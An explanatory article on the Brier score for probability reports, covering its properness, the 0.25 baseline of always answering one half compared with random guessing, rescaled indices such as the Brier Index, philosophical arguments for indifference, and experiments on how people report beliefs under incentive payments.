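# Mean squared error as a score for probability reports, and the constant one-half answer as its baseline

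## What does squared error measure when the answer is a probability?

Mean squared error is an old and common measure of accuracy in statistics. It is the average of the squared differences between estimates and true values. Statisticians mostly apply it to quantities such as lengths or prices, but it works just as well when the estimate is a probability and the true value is 1 or 0, depending on whether something was the case. It is then called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, a statistician at the United States Weather Bureau who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Medical researchers now use it to grade risk models, and organisers of forecasting tournaments use it to grade people and AI systems. Someone who answers "one half" to every question scores 0.25, and many informed procedures have scored worse.

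Two things go into the score. The *report* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person, a model or a calculation states for a yes-or-no claim. The *outcome* is what turned out to be the case, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The claim may concern the future (rain tomorrow) or something already settled but unknown to the reporter (whether a patient has a certain disease). Each report costs the square of its distance from the outcome, and the Brier score is the average cost over n reports:

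Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (report − outcome)²

A score of 0 means that every report was 0 or 1 and correct. A score of 1 means that every report was 0 or 1 and wrong. Suppose someone makes these five reports on a Thursday evening:

| Claim | Report | Outcome | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains tomorrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The 8:15 train leaves on time | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| The home side wins on Saturday | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
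| The parcel comes before the weekend | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| It freezes tonight | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.51, and dividing by five gives a mean of 0.102. Most of this comes from the match, even though the report of 0.6 was close to one half. Squared error grows quickly with distance from the outcome. A report 0.9 away has a squared error of 0.81, eighty-one times that of a report 0.1 away. If it had frozen that night, the squared error in the last line would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the mean for the five reports would have been 0.262, slightly worse than the 0.25 from reporting one half every time.

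### Brier's proposal and the two scales

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950) proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worried that forecasters who know the grading scheme may find it easier to work out which forecast will earn good marks than to work out the weather, and may then report something other than what they expect. Brier called this "hedging" and "playing the system". He wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". He thought this was difficult if not impossible in general, but saw one situation where it looked feasible, when the forecast is a probability. The Weather Bureau had by then tried the score for some months on experimental six-hour forecasts of rain and snow. The score drew some criticism at first, most of which Brier attributed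 to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could predict precipitation with much confidence.

Brier's formula, unlike the one above, has a term for every possible outcome. A report of 0.7 for rain is also a report of 0.3 for no rain, and Brier's version adds both squared distances. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. For a yes-or-no claim the two distances are always equal, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the single-term score. The ten rain forecasts in his illustration scored 0.19 by his formula, which is 0.095 by the single-term one. For questions with only two outcomes, the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* prefers the single-term form because it is simpler. "Brier score" here means that form, from 0 to 1, unless a source's own scale is under discussion. Brier's version is useful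 when there are more than two possible outcomes, such as which of five candidates will win.

Some papers still use the 0-to-2 scale, and a reader who overlooks this may mistake a good score for a bad one. Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami (2023), in *Compromising improves forecasting*, reanalysed data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast geopolitical events for a tournament funded by the US government. They add up both terms, so a fifty-fifty forecast scores 0.5. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), on another such tournament, also uses the 0-to-2 scale.

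Halving such scores makes them comparable with the 0.25 baseline only if every question has two outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on questions from a prediction market and reports a best score of 0.546. Half of that is 0.273, which can't be meaningfully compared with the constant one-half answer's 0.25 because 190 of the 230 events were questions with several options. On those, the uninformed answer spreads the probability evenly, which scores 1 − 1/K for K options before halving: 0.5 with two options and 0.8 with five. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses the 0-to-1 score but publishes it as an index, 100 × (1 − √score), on which higher is better. A Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50 on that index, and 0.16 becomes 60.

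### The expected score

What a single report costs depends on luck. To see what the score encourages, one has to average the luck out. Let a claim be true with probability p, and let the report be r. With probability p the outcome is 1 and the cost is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p the outcome is 0 and the cost is r². The expected cost is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p

Adding and subtracting p² puts this into a more telling form:

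expected score = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first part does not contain r, so the report does not affect it. It measures the uncertainty in the claim, which is 0.25 when p is one half, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 only when the answer is certain. The second part is the reporter's own error, the squared distance between the report and the probability. If p = 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.22 for a report of 0.8, and 0.30 for a report of 1. Any report other than p increases the expected squared error, so the best report is p.

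Brier wanted his score to have this property. Statisticians call a score *proper* if its expected value is best when reporters state the probability they hold, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word to Winkler and Murphy (1968) and the idea at least as far back as Good (1952). Brier had already expressed the gist when he wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

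The probability p can be read in two ways. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, consider it misleading to speak of the true probability of an event. For them, p is what a particular forecaster believes, and two forecasters may believe different things about the same frost. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, writes for medical researchers and assumes that each patient has a true risk which nobody can observe. The algebra is the same on either reading, but the conclusions differ. If p is the reporter's belief, the formula shows that reporters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. If p is the frequency with which such claims come true, it shows that accurate reports score best in the long run. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set these as separate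 exercises. In one, a forecaster named Babur is tempted to publish a number he does not believe, and a proper score removes the temptation. In the other, he sincerely believes the wrong number and loses over time to Alice, who believes the right one.

Squaring may look like an arbitrary choice, and the plain distance between report and outcome like the more natural one. Plain distance, or absolute error, fails this test badly. Its expected value is

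p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r

which is a straight line in r, and a sloping line has its lowest point at one end. With p = 0.7 the honest report has an expected cost of 0.42, while a report of 1 costs only 0.30. Whoever thinks a claim likelier than not should thus round up to 1, and whoever thinks it less likely should round down to 0. At exactly one half the line is flat, and every report costs the same. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, objects that such extreme answers lose all the nuance of a probability. The reason for the difference is a familiar one in statistics: the average is the number with the smallest expected squared distance from an uncertain quantity, while the median has the smallest expected absolute distance. The average of an outcome coded 0 or 1 is its probability. Its median, except in the case of an even chance, is just 0 or 1.

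Under squared error, an error of a given size adds the same amount to the expected score in either direction and at any p, and small errors add very little: being off by 0.1 adds 0.01. Hoessly repeats an example in which an event has a 10 percent chance and two models report 0 and 0.25. Their expected scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the model that rules the event out wins. Many people would prefer the second model, certainly if the event were a heart attack. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, favors the second model because its penalty grows without limit as the probability reported for something that happens approaches zero. Which score is more suitable depends on how much harm false certainty would do in practice, and properness alone does not determine that.

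### Expected scores and actual ones

The formula gives an average over imagined repetitions, but a real set of questions plays out only once, so its score is partly luck. If the five Thursday reports had been exactly the right probabilities, their expected score would have been the average of 0.09, 0.16, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, which is 0.158. The actual score of 0.102 was better than that. It would have been much worse if there had been a frost, even though the reporter would have understood trains and weather just as well.

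Adding more questions reduces the effect of luck on the score, but slowly. Hoessly simulated sets of questions whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with reports equal to those probabilities. Even these faultless reports typically scored 0.167. With 300 questions, 95 percent of the simulated scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190, and with 1,000 questions between 0.154 and 0.179. When he randomly shifted the reports by up to 0.2 in either direction, the typical score rose to 0.179, still well inside the range for faultless reports on 300 questions. A gap of about 0.01 between two forecasters who answered different questions is therefore weak evidence about either of them.

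Questions also differ in how uncertain they are, and asking more of them doesn't remove that problem. In another of Hoessly's simulations, reports that overstated every person's risk of osteoporosis by 0.1 typically scored 0.064, while faultless reports of each person's probability of smoking scored 0.168. In that population, 7 percent had osteoporosis and 26 percent smoked, and the difference in p(1 − p) outweighed the reporting error. Gneiting and Raftery therefore hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

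### Base rate, calibration, overconfidence and resolution

Four terms help explain a score. The *base rate* is the share of questions in a set whose outcome is yes. In the Thursday example, it is two out of five, or 0.4.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it snows on about 90 percent of the days for which they report a 90 percent chance of snow, on about 20 percent of the days for which they report a 20 percent chance, and so on. Calibration is a property of many reports together, so a single report of 0.9 followed by a day without snow is almost no evidence about it.

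*Overconfidence* is a form of bad calibration in which the reports lie further from the base rate than the observed frequencies do. For example, in a set where half of the claims are true, a reporter might give some claims a probability of 90 percent when only 70 percent of them are true, and others 10 percent when 30 percent are true. The reporter can partly distinguish true claims from false ones, but the reported probabilities exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

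*Resolution* is how far a procedure's reports separate groups of questions with different frequencies of yes. A forecaster has more resolution if it rains on 80 percent of the days marked as wet and 10 percent of the days marked as dry than if the figures are 45 and 35 percent. Resolution depends on how well the reports sort the questions, not on the probabilities attached to them, so an overconfident reporter may have high resolution. Wang and colleagues point out that an AI forecaster that separates yes from no well can score well while being overconfident, which is a problem for anyone who has to weigh its probabilities against costs.

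Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Brier remarked that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough, because one must also know how often the forecasts are close to 0 or 1, where they help most. The Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution, so a low score does not prove that forecasts are well calibrated. The osteoporosis reports scored 0.064, yet they would have told a group of patients that their average risk was about 17 percent when 7 percent of them had the disease.

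## What score can be had with no knowledge at all?

Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the forecasting platform Metaculus, said on the podcast *Rationally Speaking* that the platform had a Brier score of 0.072 on about 80 recent questions. The host, Julia Galef, replied that she had no frame of reference for that number. Aguirre gave her two comparisons, which *Can you cheat the Brier score?* quotes. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25, and someone who picks a probability at random each time scores 0.33. The random guesser scores about a third worse, although neither person knows anything about the questions.

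### Four simple procedures

A report of 0.5 is 0.5 away from the outcome whether the answer is yes or no, so its squared error is always 0.25, and so is its average over any set of questions. This makes one half a convenient stand-in for a missing answer. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes a benchmark for AI forecasters that enters 0.5 as an "uninformed" forecast when a model skips a question generated from a database. On questions from prediction markets, the benchmark enters the crowd's forecast instead, so that nobody gains an advantage just by copying it from the market's website. A model that never answered would therefore score 0.25 on the database questions and get the crowd's score on the market questions.

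Now let the report be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the outcome is 0, a report of r costs r², and the average of r² over the interval is

∫₀¹ r² dr = 1/3

If the outcome is 1, the penalty is (1 − r)². Since 1 − r is spread as evenly as r, the average is again 1/3. The average distance from the outcome is still 0.5, as it was for the constant answer, but squaring raises the average penalty when the distances vary. Two draws that are 0.1 and 0.9 away have an average penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for two draws that are each 0.5 away. Metaculus staff describe this reporter as someone who has no idea but thinks otherwise.

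Flipping a coin to choose between certain yes and certain no is worse still. Each report is equally likely to be right, scoring 0, or wrong, scoring 1, so the expected score is 0.5. Unlike the constant answer, both random procedures can score below 0.25 by luck. Over ten questions, the coin flipper needs at least eight right answers to do so, and the chance is about 5 percent. Over a hundred questions, it takes at least 76, and the chance is less than one in a million.

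The base-rate answer needs one piece of knowledge, the share b of questions whose outcome is yes. Reporting b every time costs (1 − b)² on a share b of the questions and b² on the rest:

b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b)

Always reporting the base rate b gives an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when b is one half, 0.16 when b is 0.2, and 0.09 when b is 0.1. This is never above the 0.25 earned by always answering one half, so it is the harder baseline to beat whenever somebody could have known b in advance. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call a person who answers this way a "base rate judge".

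Researchers don't always mean the same procedure by "chance" or "random". *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives the score of a chance system as 0.25, while *Foresight Arena* (2026), on another benchmark for AI forecasters, gives a random predictor's score as about 1/3. A forecaster who scores 0.30 therefore does worse than Murphy's chance system but better than *Foresight Arena*'s random predictor.

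### One formula for all of them

These procedures all produce *uninformative reports*, meaning reports that are statistically independent of the outcome. Yes is just as frequent among the questions that receive a report of 0.2 as among those that receive 0.9. How the reports are produced doesn't matter, so a long calculation on inputs unrelated to the outcome is as uninformative as a coin flip.

The score of any such procedure follows from the expected cost of a single report, p(1 − p) + (r − p)². If the report is uninformative, the frequency of yes is b whatever the report happens to be, so b can replace p. Write R for a report that varies from question to question. Averaging over its values gives b(1 − b) plus the average of (R − b)². That average in turn splits into the spread of the reports around their own mean and the distance of this mean from b:

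expected score = b(1 − b) + variance of R + (mean of R − b)²

The variance is the average squared distance of the reports from their mean. It is 0 for a constant answer, 1/12 for a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and 1/4 for the coin flip. The formula then gives these scores:

| Procedure | Mean report | Variance | Score if b = 0.5 | Score if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
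| Always the base rate | b | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Random number from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1/12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Coin flip between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always certain yes | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If uninformative reports average one half, the score is 0.25 plus the variance of the reports, whatever the base rate b, because b(1 − b) + (0.5 − b)² = 0.25. This is why three rows of the table have the same score in both columns. The variance can only add to the score, so someone whose reports are uninformative would always do better to replace them all with their average.

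The five Thursday reports from the previous section show how much this matters. The base rate was 0.4, the mean report 0.54 and the variance about 0.090. If someone had made the same five reports but assigned them to the five claims by lot, the expected score would have been

0.24 + 0.090 + 0.020 = 0.35

which is worse than drawing numbers at random. The actual score was 0.102. Nearly 0.25 of the score thus depended on attaching each report to the right claim.

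Merkle and Hartman set out the general identity, which Yates published in 1982. It subtracts twice the covariance between reports and outcomes from the three terms in the formula above. Covariance is positive when reports tend to be higher for claims that turn out to be true, and for the Thursday reports it was 0.124. An uninformative report has zero covariance, so the identity reduces to that formula. Merkle and Hartman also show that a wrong average often adds very little to the score. If an outcome occurs 40 percent of the time and the average report for it is 0.5, the penalty is 0.01 on the scale used here. It is 0.02 on theirs, which adds up the squares for all the options and so doubles the values for yes-or-no questions. Variation in the reports can add far more. Vilar (2024), in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend*, derives a matching condition for a related score,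 under which variation in a forecast improves the expected score only if the forecast's covariance with the outcome is more than half its variance.

The formula can be checked against a simulation in *Robust Inference Policies* (Lehner, 2013; first released in 1990). Lehner compared several ways of combining evidence about a hypothesis while adding more and more error to their inputs, and used 0.25 and 0.33 as reference points. One procedure counts pros and cons. It starts from 0.5 and moves the report up or down by 0.1 for each of five considerations, which are the initial probability and four pieces of evidence. At the highest error setting, the inputs are random numbers unrelated to the truth, so each move is a coin flip that adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance. The total variance is 0.05, and the formula predicts a score of 0.30. Lehner obtained 0.296 over 1,000 simulated cases.

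### The same baseline on other scales

The uninformed answer's score of 1 − 1/k on Brier's original scale is the sum of two parts. The option that turns out to be right costs (1 − 1/k)², and the k − 1 others cost (1/k)² each:

(k − 1)²/k² + (k − 1)/k² = (k − 1)/k = 1 − 1/k

The organisers of the tournament in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* regarded beating this figure as the least a forecaster should do. When questions differ in their number of options, the baseline for the set is the average of the baselines for each question. It was 0.771 for the prediction-market questions of Ye and colleagues, which corresponds to between four and five options per question. When a model gave no usable answer, Ye and colleagues assigned equal probability to every option. This happened on 19 percent of gpt-oss-120b's forecasts when the model had research tools but no memory of its earlier forecasts.

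The *ranked probability score* is for categories that have an order. The M6 financial forecasting competition, for example, asked in which fifth of the field each of 100 assets would finish. The score compares cumulative probabilities, such as the probability of finishing in the lowest fifth or the lowest two fifths, so the penalty is smaller for a near miss than for a wide one. Vilar gives the score for equal probabilities as 0.16. This is an average: the same answer scores 0.24 if the asset finishes in the top or bottom fifth and 0.08 if it finishes in the middle. Whether an asset finishes in the lowest fifth is a yes-or-no question with a base rate b of 0.2, and the questions for the wider groups have base rates of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Averaging b(1 − b) over all five gives 0.16, so this baseline comes from answering each question with its base rate, not with one-half. Choosing a fifth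 at random and reporting it as certain scores 0.32, which is twice the baseline, just as the coin flip's 0.50 is twice 0.25.

Under the *logarithmic score*, as *Proper Scoring Rules* defines it, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Answering one half gives a penalty of the natural log of 2, about 0.693, whatever the outcome. Answering with a random number between 0 and 1 gives an average penalty of 1. Choosing between 0 and 1 by coin flip gives an infinite expected penalty, because a single report of 0 for something that happens has an infinite penalty. Metaculus publishes a version of this score on which, as Murphy explains, one half earns 0 points and a certain, correct answer earns 100.

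### The Brier Index

Few people have a feel for squared probabilities, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index, 100% × (1 − √Brier score), which Wang and colleagues also use. In 2026 it became the main measure on the ForecastBench leaderboard. A forecaster who reports 0.7 for everything that happens and 0.3 for everything that does not has a Brier score of 0.09 and an index of 70%. The index is not the percentage of answers that were right. In an example from Kučinskas and colleagues, a forecaster who reports 51 percent for everything that happens and 49 percent for everything else is on the right side of one half every time but gets an index of only 51%.

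The leaderboard also adjusts for difficulty, because different forecasters answer different questions. Murphy describes how the organisers subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from its Brier score and then shift the results so that the constant one-half answer again gets 0.25, or 50% on the index. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes 50% as the mark of an uninformed guess. That is correct if the guess is one half. Random guesses do worse, as this comparison for large sets of yes-or-no questions shows:

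| Scale | Always one half | Random number from 0 to 1 | Coin flip between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Brier's original scale | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.69 | 1.00 | infinite |
| Brier Index | 50% | 42% | 29% |
| Absolute error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kučinskas and colleagues at first called the index strictly proper, on the ground that it always rises when the Brier score falls. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, objected, and on 5 March 2026 the authors withdrew the claim. The mistake is easiest to see with a single question. The square root of a squared distance is the distance itself, so the index becomes

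100% × (1 − |report − outcome|)

This index is one minus the absolute error, so it has the same flaw of rewarding reports of 0 or 1. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, an honest report of 0.7 scores 58% on average, while a report of 1 scores 70%.

The index puts finished sets of scores in the same order as the Brier score, but that does not make it proper, because properness concerns expected scores and the expected value of a square root is not the square root of the expected value. The two get closer as questions are added, because the Brier score then varies less by luck. For ten independent claims that each have a 70 percent chance, Kučinskas and colleagues found that the best report is very close to the honest one. If the reporter gives the same number for all ten, the best report is about 0.72. ForecastBench tests each model on hundreds of questions, so the incentive to exaggerate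 should be very small there, though questions that depend on the same event reduce it less than independent ones do. The index would be a poor choice for a quiz with one or two questions.

It also matters that the leaderboard averages the squared errors before taking the root. If the organisers had taken the root for each question and then averaged, they would have been ranking by absolute error. Absolute error is linear in the report, so the expected error of an uninformative report depends only on the report's mean. The constant answer, the random number and the coin flip all have a mean of one-half, so each would have an expected score of 50%.

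## Why is one half the safest answer?

A report of r costs (1 − r)² if the outcome is yes and r² if it is no. The difference between these costs is

(1 − r)² − r² = 1 − 2r

which is zero only when r is one half. Anyone who reports another number is betting on one of the outcomes, at least a little. Let d be the distance of the report from one half. A report that leans the right way costs (0.5 − d)², and one that leans the wrong way costs

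(0.5 + d)² = 0.25 + d + d²

so the worst case is above 0.25 for every report except one half. A report of 0.6 costs either 0.16 or 0.36. Compared with one half, the reporter stands to gain 0.09 or lose 0.11. With a report of 0.9, the possible gain is 0.24 and the possible loss is 0.56.

No procedure can guarantee an expected squared error below 0.25. Suppose a fair coin decides every outcome. A report that differs from one half by d then has an expected squared error of 0.25 + d², so no report, and no random mixture of reports, can average below 0.25. A procedure that guaranteed a lower expected error for all possible outcomes would also average below 0.25 against the coin, which is impossible.

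The argument assumes that every combination of outcomes is possible. If exactly one of three claims is true, reporting one half for each still gives a mean squared error of 0.25, but reporting one third for each gives (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)/3, or about 0.222, whichever claim is true.

### An argument for spreading belief evenly

According to the *Principle of Indifference*, someone with no evidence on a question should divide their belief equally among the possibilities. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends the principle by appeal to accuracy alone in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*. He argues that people without evidence who spread their *credences*, or degrees of belief, unevenly risk greater inaccuracy than they need to. The proof just given shows this for a single yes-or-no claim under squared error. With three possibilities, credences of one third each give an error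 of 0.67 on Brier's original scale, whichever possibility is true. Credences of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an error of 0.375 if the favored possibility is true and 0.875 if it isn't. Pettigrew extends the result to a broad range of accuracy measures.

The usual way to choose a report is by its expected score, which requires a probability p for the claim. In the blog post *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020), Pettigrew points out that someone with no evidence has no such probability. He therefore turned to rules that economists and statisticians had devised for choosing without probabilities. The most cautious of them is Abraham Wald's *maximin*, which selects the option whose worst result is least bad. Applied to credences, it requires equal credence in each possibility.

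*Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017), a comment on Pettigrew's book about accuracy, examined how far his argument depends on choosing a rule as cautious as maximin. Pettigrew later gave up the claim that rationality requires maximin. His *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021) describes a choice between two options. The first is worth either 1 or very slightly more, and the second is worth either very slightly less than 1 or 1,000. Maximin requires the first because its worst case is very slightly better, but Pettigrew thinks the second is at least permissible.

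A less cautious rule, due to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives a weight λ to the best case and 1 − λ to the worst. For a report r of one half or more, the weighted cost under squared error is

λ(1 − r)² + (1 − λ)r² = λ(1 − λ) + (r − λ)²

This is the formula for the expected score with λ in place of p. If λ is above one half, the best report is λ or, by symmetry, 1 − λ. If λ is one half or less, the best report is one half. So someone who gives the best case 40 percent of the weight, which is far from extreme caution, should still answer one half. Pettigrew proves the general version, in which an even spread over n possibilities is best as long as λ is at most 1/n. The result is the same for every strictly proper score.

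People who like risk get a different answer. With λ at 0.7, they should report either 0.7 or 0.3, which the rule ranks equally. If they toss a coin to choose, their expected squared error is the average of 0.09 and 0.49, which is 0.29 whether or not the event happens. That is 0.04 more than the error from always answering one half, but it gives them a chance at an error of only 0.09. Pettigrew regards such attitudes to risk as rational within limits that he leaves open. On his later view, a person without evidence may spread their credences evenly but doesn't have to.

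Another objection is that the even spread depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Pettigrew's example is his six-year-old godson, who knew the names of only three candidates in the 2020 US presidential election: Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Jo Jorgensen. Treating the candidates alike gives Biden a probability of one third. But the boy might first divide the possibilities by whether Biden wins or loses, which gives Biden one half and the others a quarter each. In 2016 Pettigrew argued for using the finest division that the person's concepts allow, but he now rejects that argument. The worst-case proof can't show which division is right, because the safest answer to "Will Biden win?", scored alone, is one half, while the safest set of answers to "Who will win?" is one third each.

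Spreading credences evenly over the finest division can also prevent learning. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and spreads their credences evenly over all eight sequences of three tosses. After two heads, the two remaining sequences are still equally probable, so the probability of a third head is one half. With longer sequences, it would still be one half after a hundred heads. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, rejects extreme caution on the grounds that credences cannot start out even over everything if learning from experience is to be possible. Schwarz, in *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, goes further, holding that rational credences must favor some possibilities from the start, such as that observed patterns will continue and that witnesses tell the truth. In the published version of his book, Pettigrew (2022) accepts that evenly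 spread credences can prevent learning. He still permits them, "however little we like the consequences", but no longer requires them.

These objections count much more against the Principle of Indifference as a rule for a whole system of beliefs than against one half as an answer to a single question. Answering one half guarantees a score of 0.25, whether or not a rational person would want that guarantee. But the guarantee is no reason to stay at one half once evidence arrives. Even Pettigrew thinks caution matters only in choosing initial credences, which people should then update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

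### Paying people for their beliefs

Economists who want to know what participants in an experiment believe often pay them according to a proper score. In theory this makes honesty the best policy, but only for people who care about their average payment and not about its spread. Suppose a participant thinks that a claim has a probability of 0.8 and will receive $8 × (1 − squared error). Suppose also that money has diminishing value for this person, so that the utility of a payment is its square root. Four possible reports then compare as follows:

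| Report | Payment if yes | Payment if no | Average payment | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $7.68 | $2.88 | $6.72 | 2.556 |
| 0.74 | $7.46 | $3.62 | $6.69 | 2.565 |
| 0.70 | $7.28 | $4.08 | $6.64 | 2.562 |
| 0.50 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | 2.449 |

The honest report has the highest average payment, but a report of about 0.74 has the highest average utility. With that report, the participant gives up three cents on average in exchange for a higher payment in the bad outcome. The more someone dislikes risk, the closer their best report is to one half, and a person who cares only about the worst case does best by reporting exactly one half.

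Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) proposes a remedy, which is to pay participants in chances of winning a single prize. The experimenter draws a random number, and the participant wins if the squared error is smaller than that number. If the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error. Only two payments are possible, so the curve of the utility function between them doesn't matter, and the participant does best by maximizing the chance of winning. A participant with a belief of 0.8 wins 84 percent of the time by reporting it honestly, 83 percent by reporting 0.7, and 75 percent by reporting one half.

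Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people paid in this way do report honestly. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh that they would select a red or a blue urn at random, and gave the chance of red, for example 8 in 10. The students then had to report the probability that the urn was red. The correct answer was the number they had just heard, so any other report was false in the researchers' terms. Each student did this in ten rounds, with a prize of $8. All the students learned that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning, but different groups learned different amounts about how the payment worked:

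| Information about the payment | False reports when the chance was 0.5 | False reports when it was 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances and a calculator that combined them | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Description of the rule in words | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| No details | 23.7% | 20.3% |

When the students could see exactly what each report would earn and the correct answer was not one half, more than half of the reports were false. Most of these false reports lay between the correct answer and one half, and the average error was about 0.17. Without those details, reports no longer tended towards one half. In another group, which learned the chances gradually from feedback after each round, false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

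Some students seem to have liked that a report of one half wins 75 percent of the time with either urn. One wrote that "leaving each chance at 75 percent was my best chance" of making money, which is wrong whenever the chance of red differs from one half. The calculator helped, so part of the problem was probably that students found it hard to combine two chances into one. The penalty for misreporting was also small. Reporting 0.7 when the true chance is 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises it by 15 points if the less likely urn turns up. Risk aversion doesn't explain the misreporting. The lottery should make it irrelevant, and the students' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who would misreport.

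Danz and colleagues also ran an online version with ordinary squared-error payment, where risk aversion could matter. When the correct answer was not one half, participants who saw the details made false reports 39.2 percent of the time, compared with 25.6 percent for those who didn't. Again, measured attitudes to risk did not predict the false reports. The utility calculation above shows why a risk-averse person should shade reports towards one half, but these results give little reason to think risk aversion is the main cause when people do.

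The effect is large enough to change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which participants estimate how they rank in a group of four. When participants did not see the details of the lottery payment, men put their chance of ranking first about 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did. When participants saw the details, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, mainly because men's reports moved towards the center.

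Hiding the details is an awkward solution, since participants are supposed to respond to the incentives. Another option is not to pay for accuracy. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several payment methods with simple unpaid reports, and the theoretically better methods did not always produce better data.

Even if participants understood the lottery perfectly, payment by lottery would still assume that they have no stake in the outcome, as Tsakas (2021) points out in *Identification of misreported beliefs*. Suppose a homeowner thinks a flood has a probability of 0.5, and would value the prize twice as much after a flood as otherwise. Her best report is 2/3 rather than one half, because it gives her a better chance of winning if there is a flood, when the prize is worth more to her.

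### Fifty as a way of saying "I don't know"

A person may also answer "50" without having any probability in mind, as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin pointed out in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999). In everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" can just mean that the speaker has no idea, and survey respondents who have to give a number may write 50 for the same reason. Such an answer gets the same safe Brier score of 0.25 as a considered judgment that the chances are even. But it misleads a researcher who averages the answers, especially for rare events. If 10 percent of respondents write 50 because they don't know, and the rest report 2 percent, the average is 6.8 percent.

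People who are unsure of their reasoning can also give reports that are too close to one half but not exactly one half. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked participants how sure they were of their answers to problems about probability. The less sure people were, the more their answers were compressed towards an intermediate value. Such a person has done some reasoning and may know which outcome is likelier, but doesn't fully trust the result. They might report perhaps 0.7 instead of 0.8, or 0.3 instead of 0.2, whereas people who mean "I don't know" report exactly 0.5. However, a cluster of reports at 0.5 doesn't prove that people are expressing ignorance. In the Pittsburgh experiment, students also had to revise their reports after seeing balls drawn from the urn. When the correct answer was close to neither one half nor certainty, 11.6 percent of those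 who saw the payment details reported exactly one half, compared with 2.9 percent of those who did not.

People sometimes return to one half after forming a definite opinion. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) told participants a story about thefts in a small town with two suspects. Some clues pointed to one suspect. Others were details of the investigation that were equally likely whoever was guilty. Participants knew these probabilities, so the irrelevant details should not have changed their reports. Instead, many participants went to exactly 0.5, even from reports that had strongly favored one suspect. The researchers classified 36.7 percent of participants as following a rule of this kind. The share was 21.6 percent when the same problem involved colored balls and urns, and 8.9 percent when the story replaced the irrelevant details with an explicit message that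 there was no new information.

These resets differ from compression, which would move a report only part of the way to one half. They also differ from the caution that Pettigrew defended, because the participants already had evidence. If that evidence supports a probability of 0.8, an honest report has an expected squared error of 0.16, and going back to one half raises it to 0.25. Albertazzi and colleagues found in simulations that resets made beliefs less accurate and greatly increased the information people needed to reach a firm conclusion.

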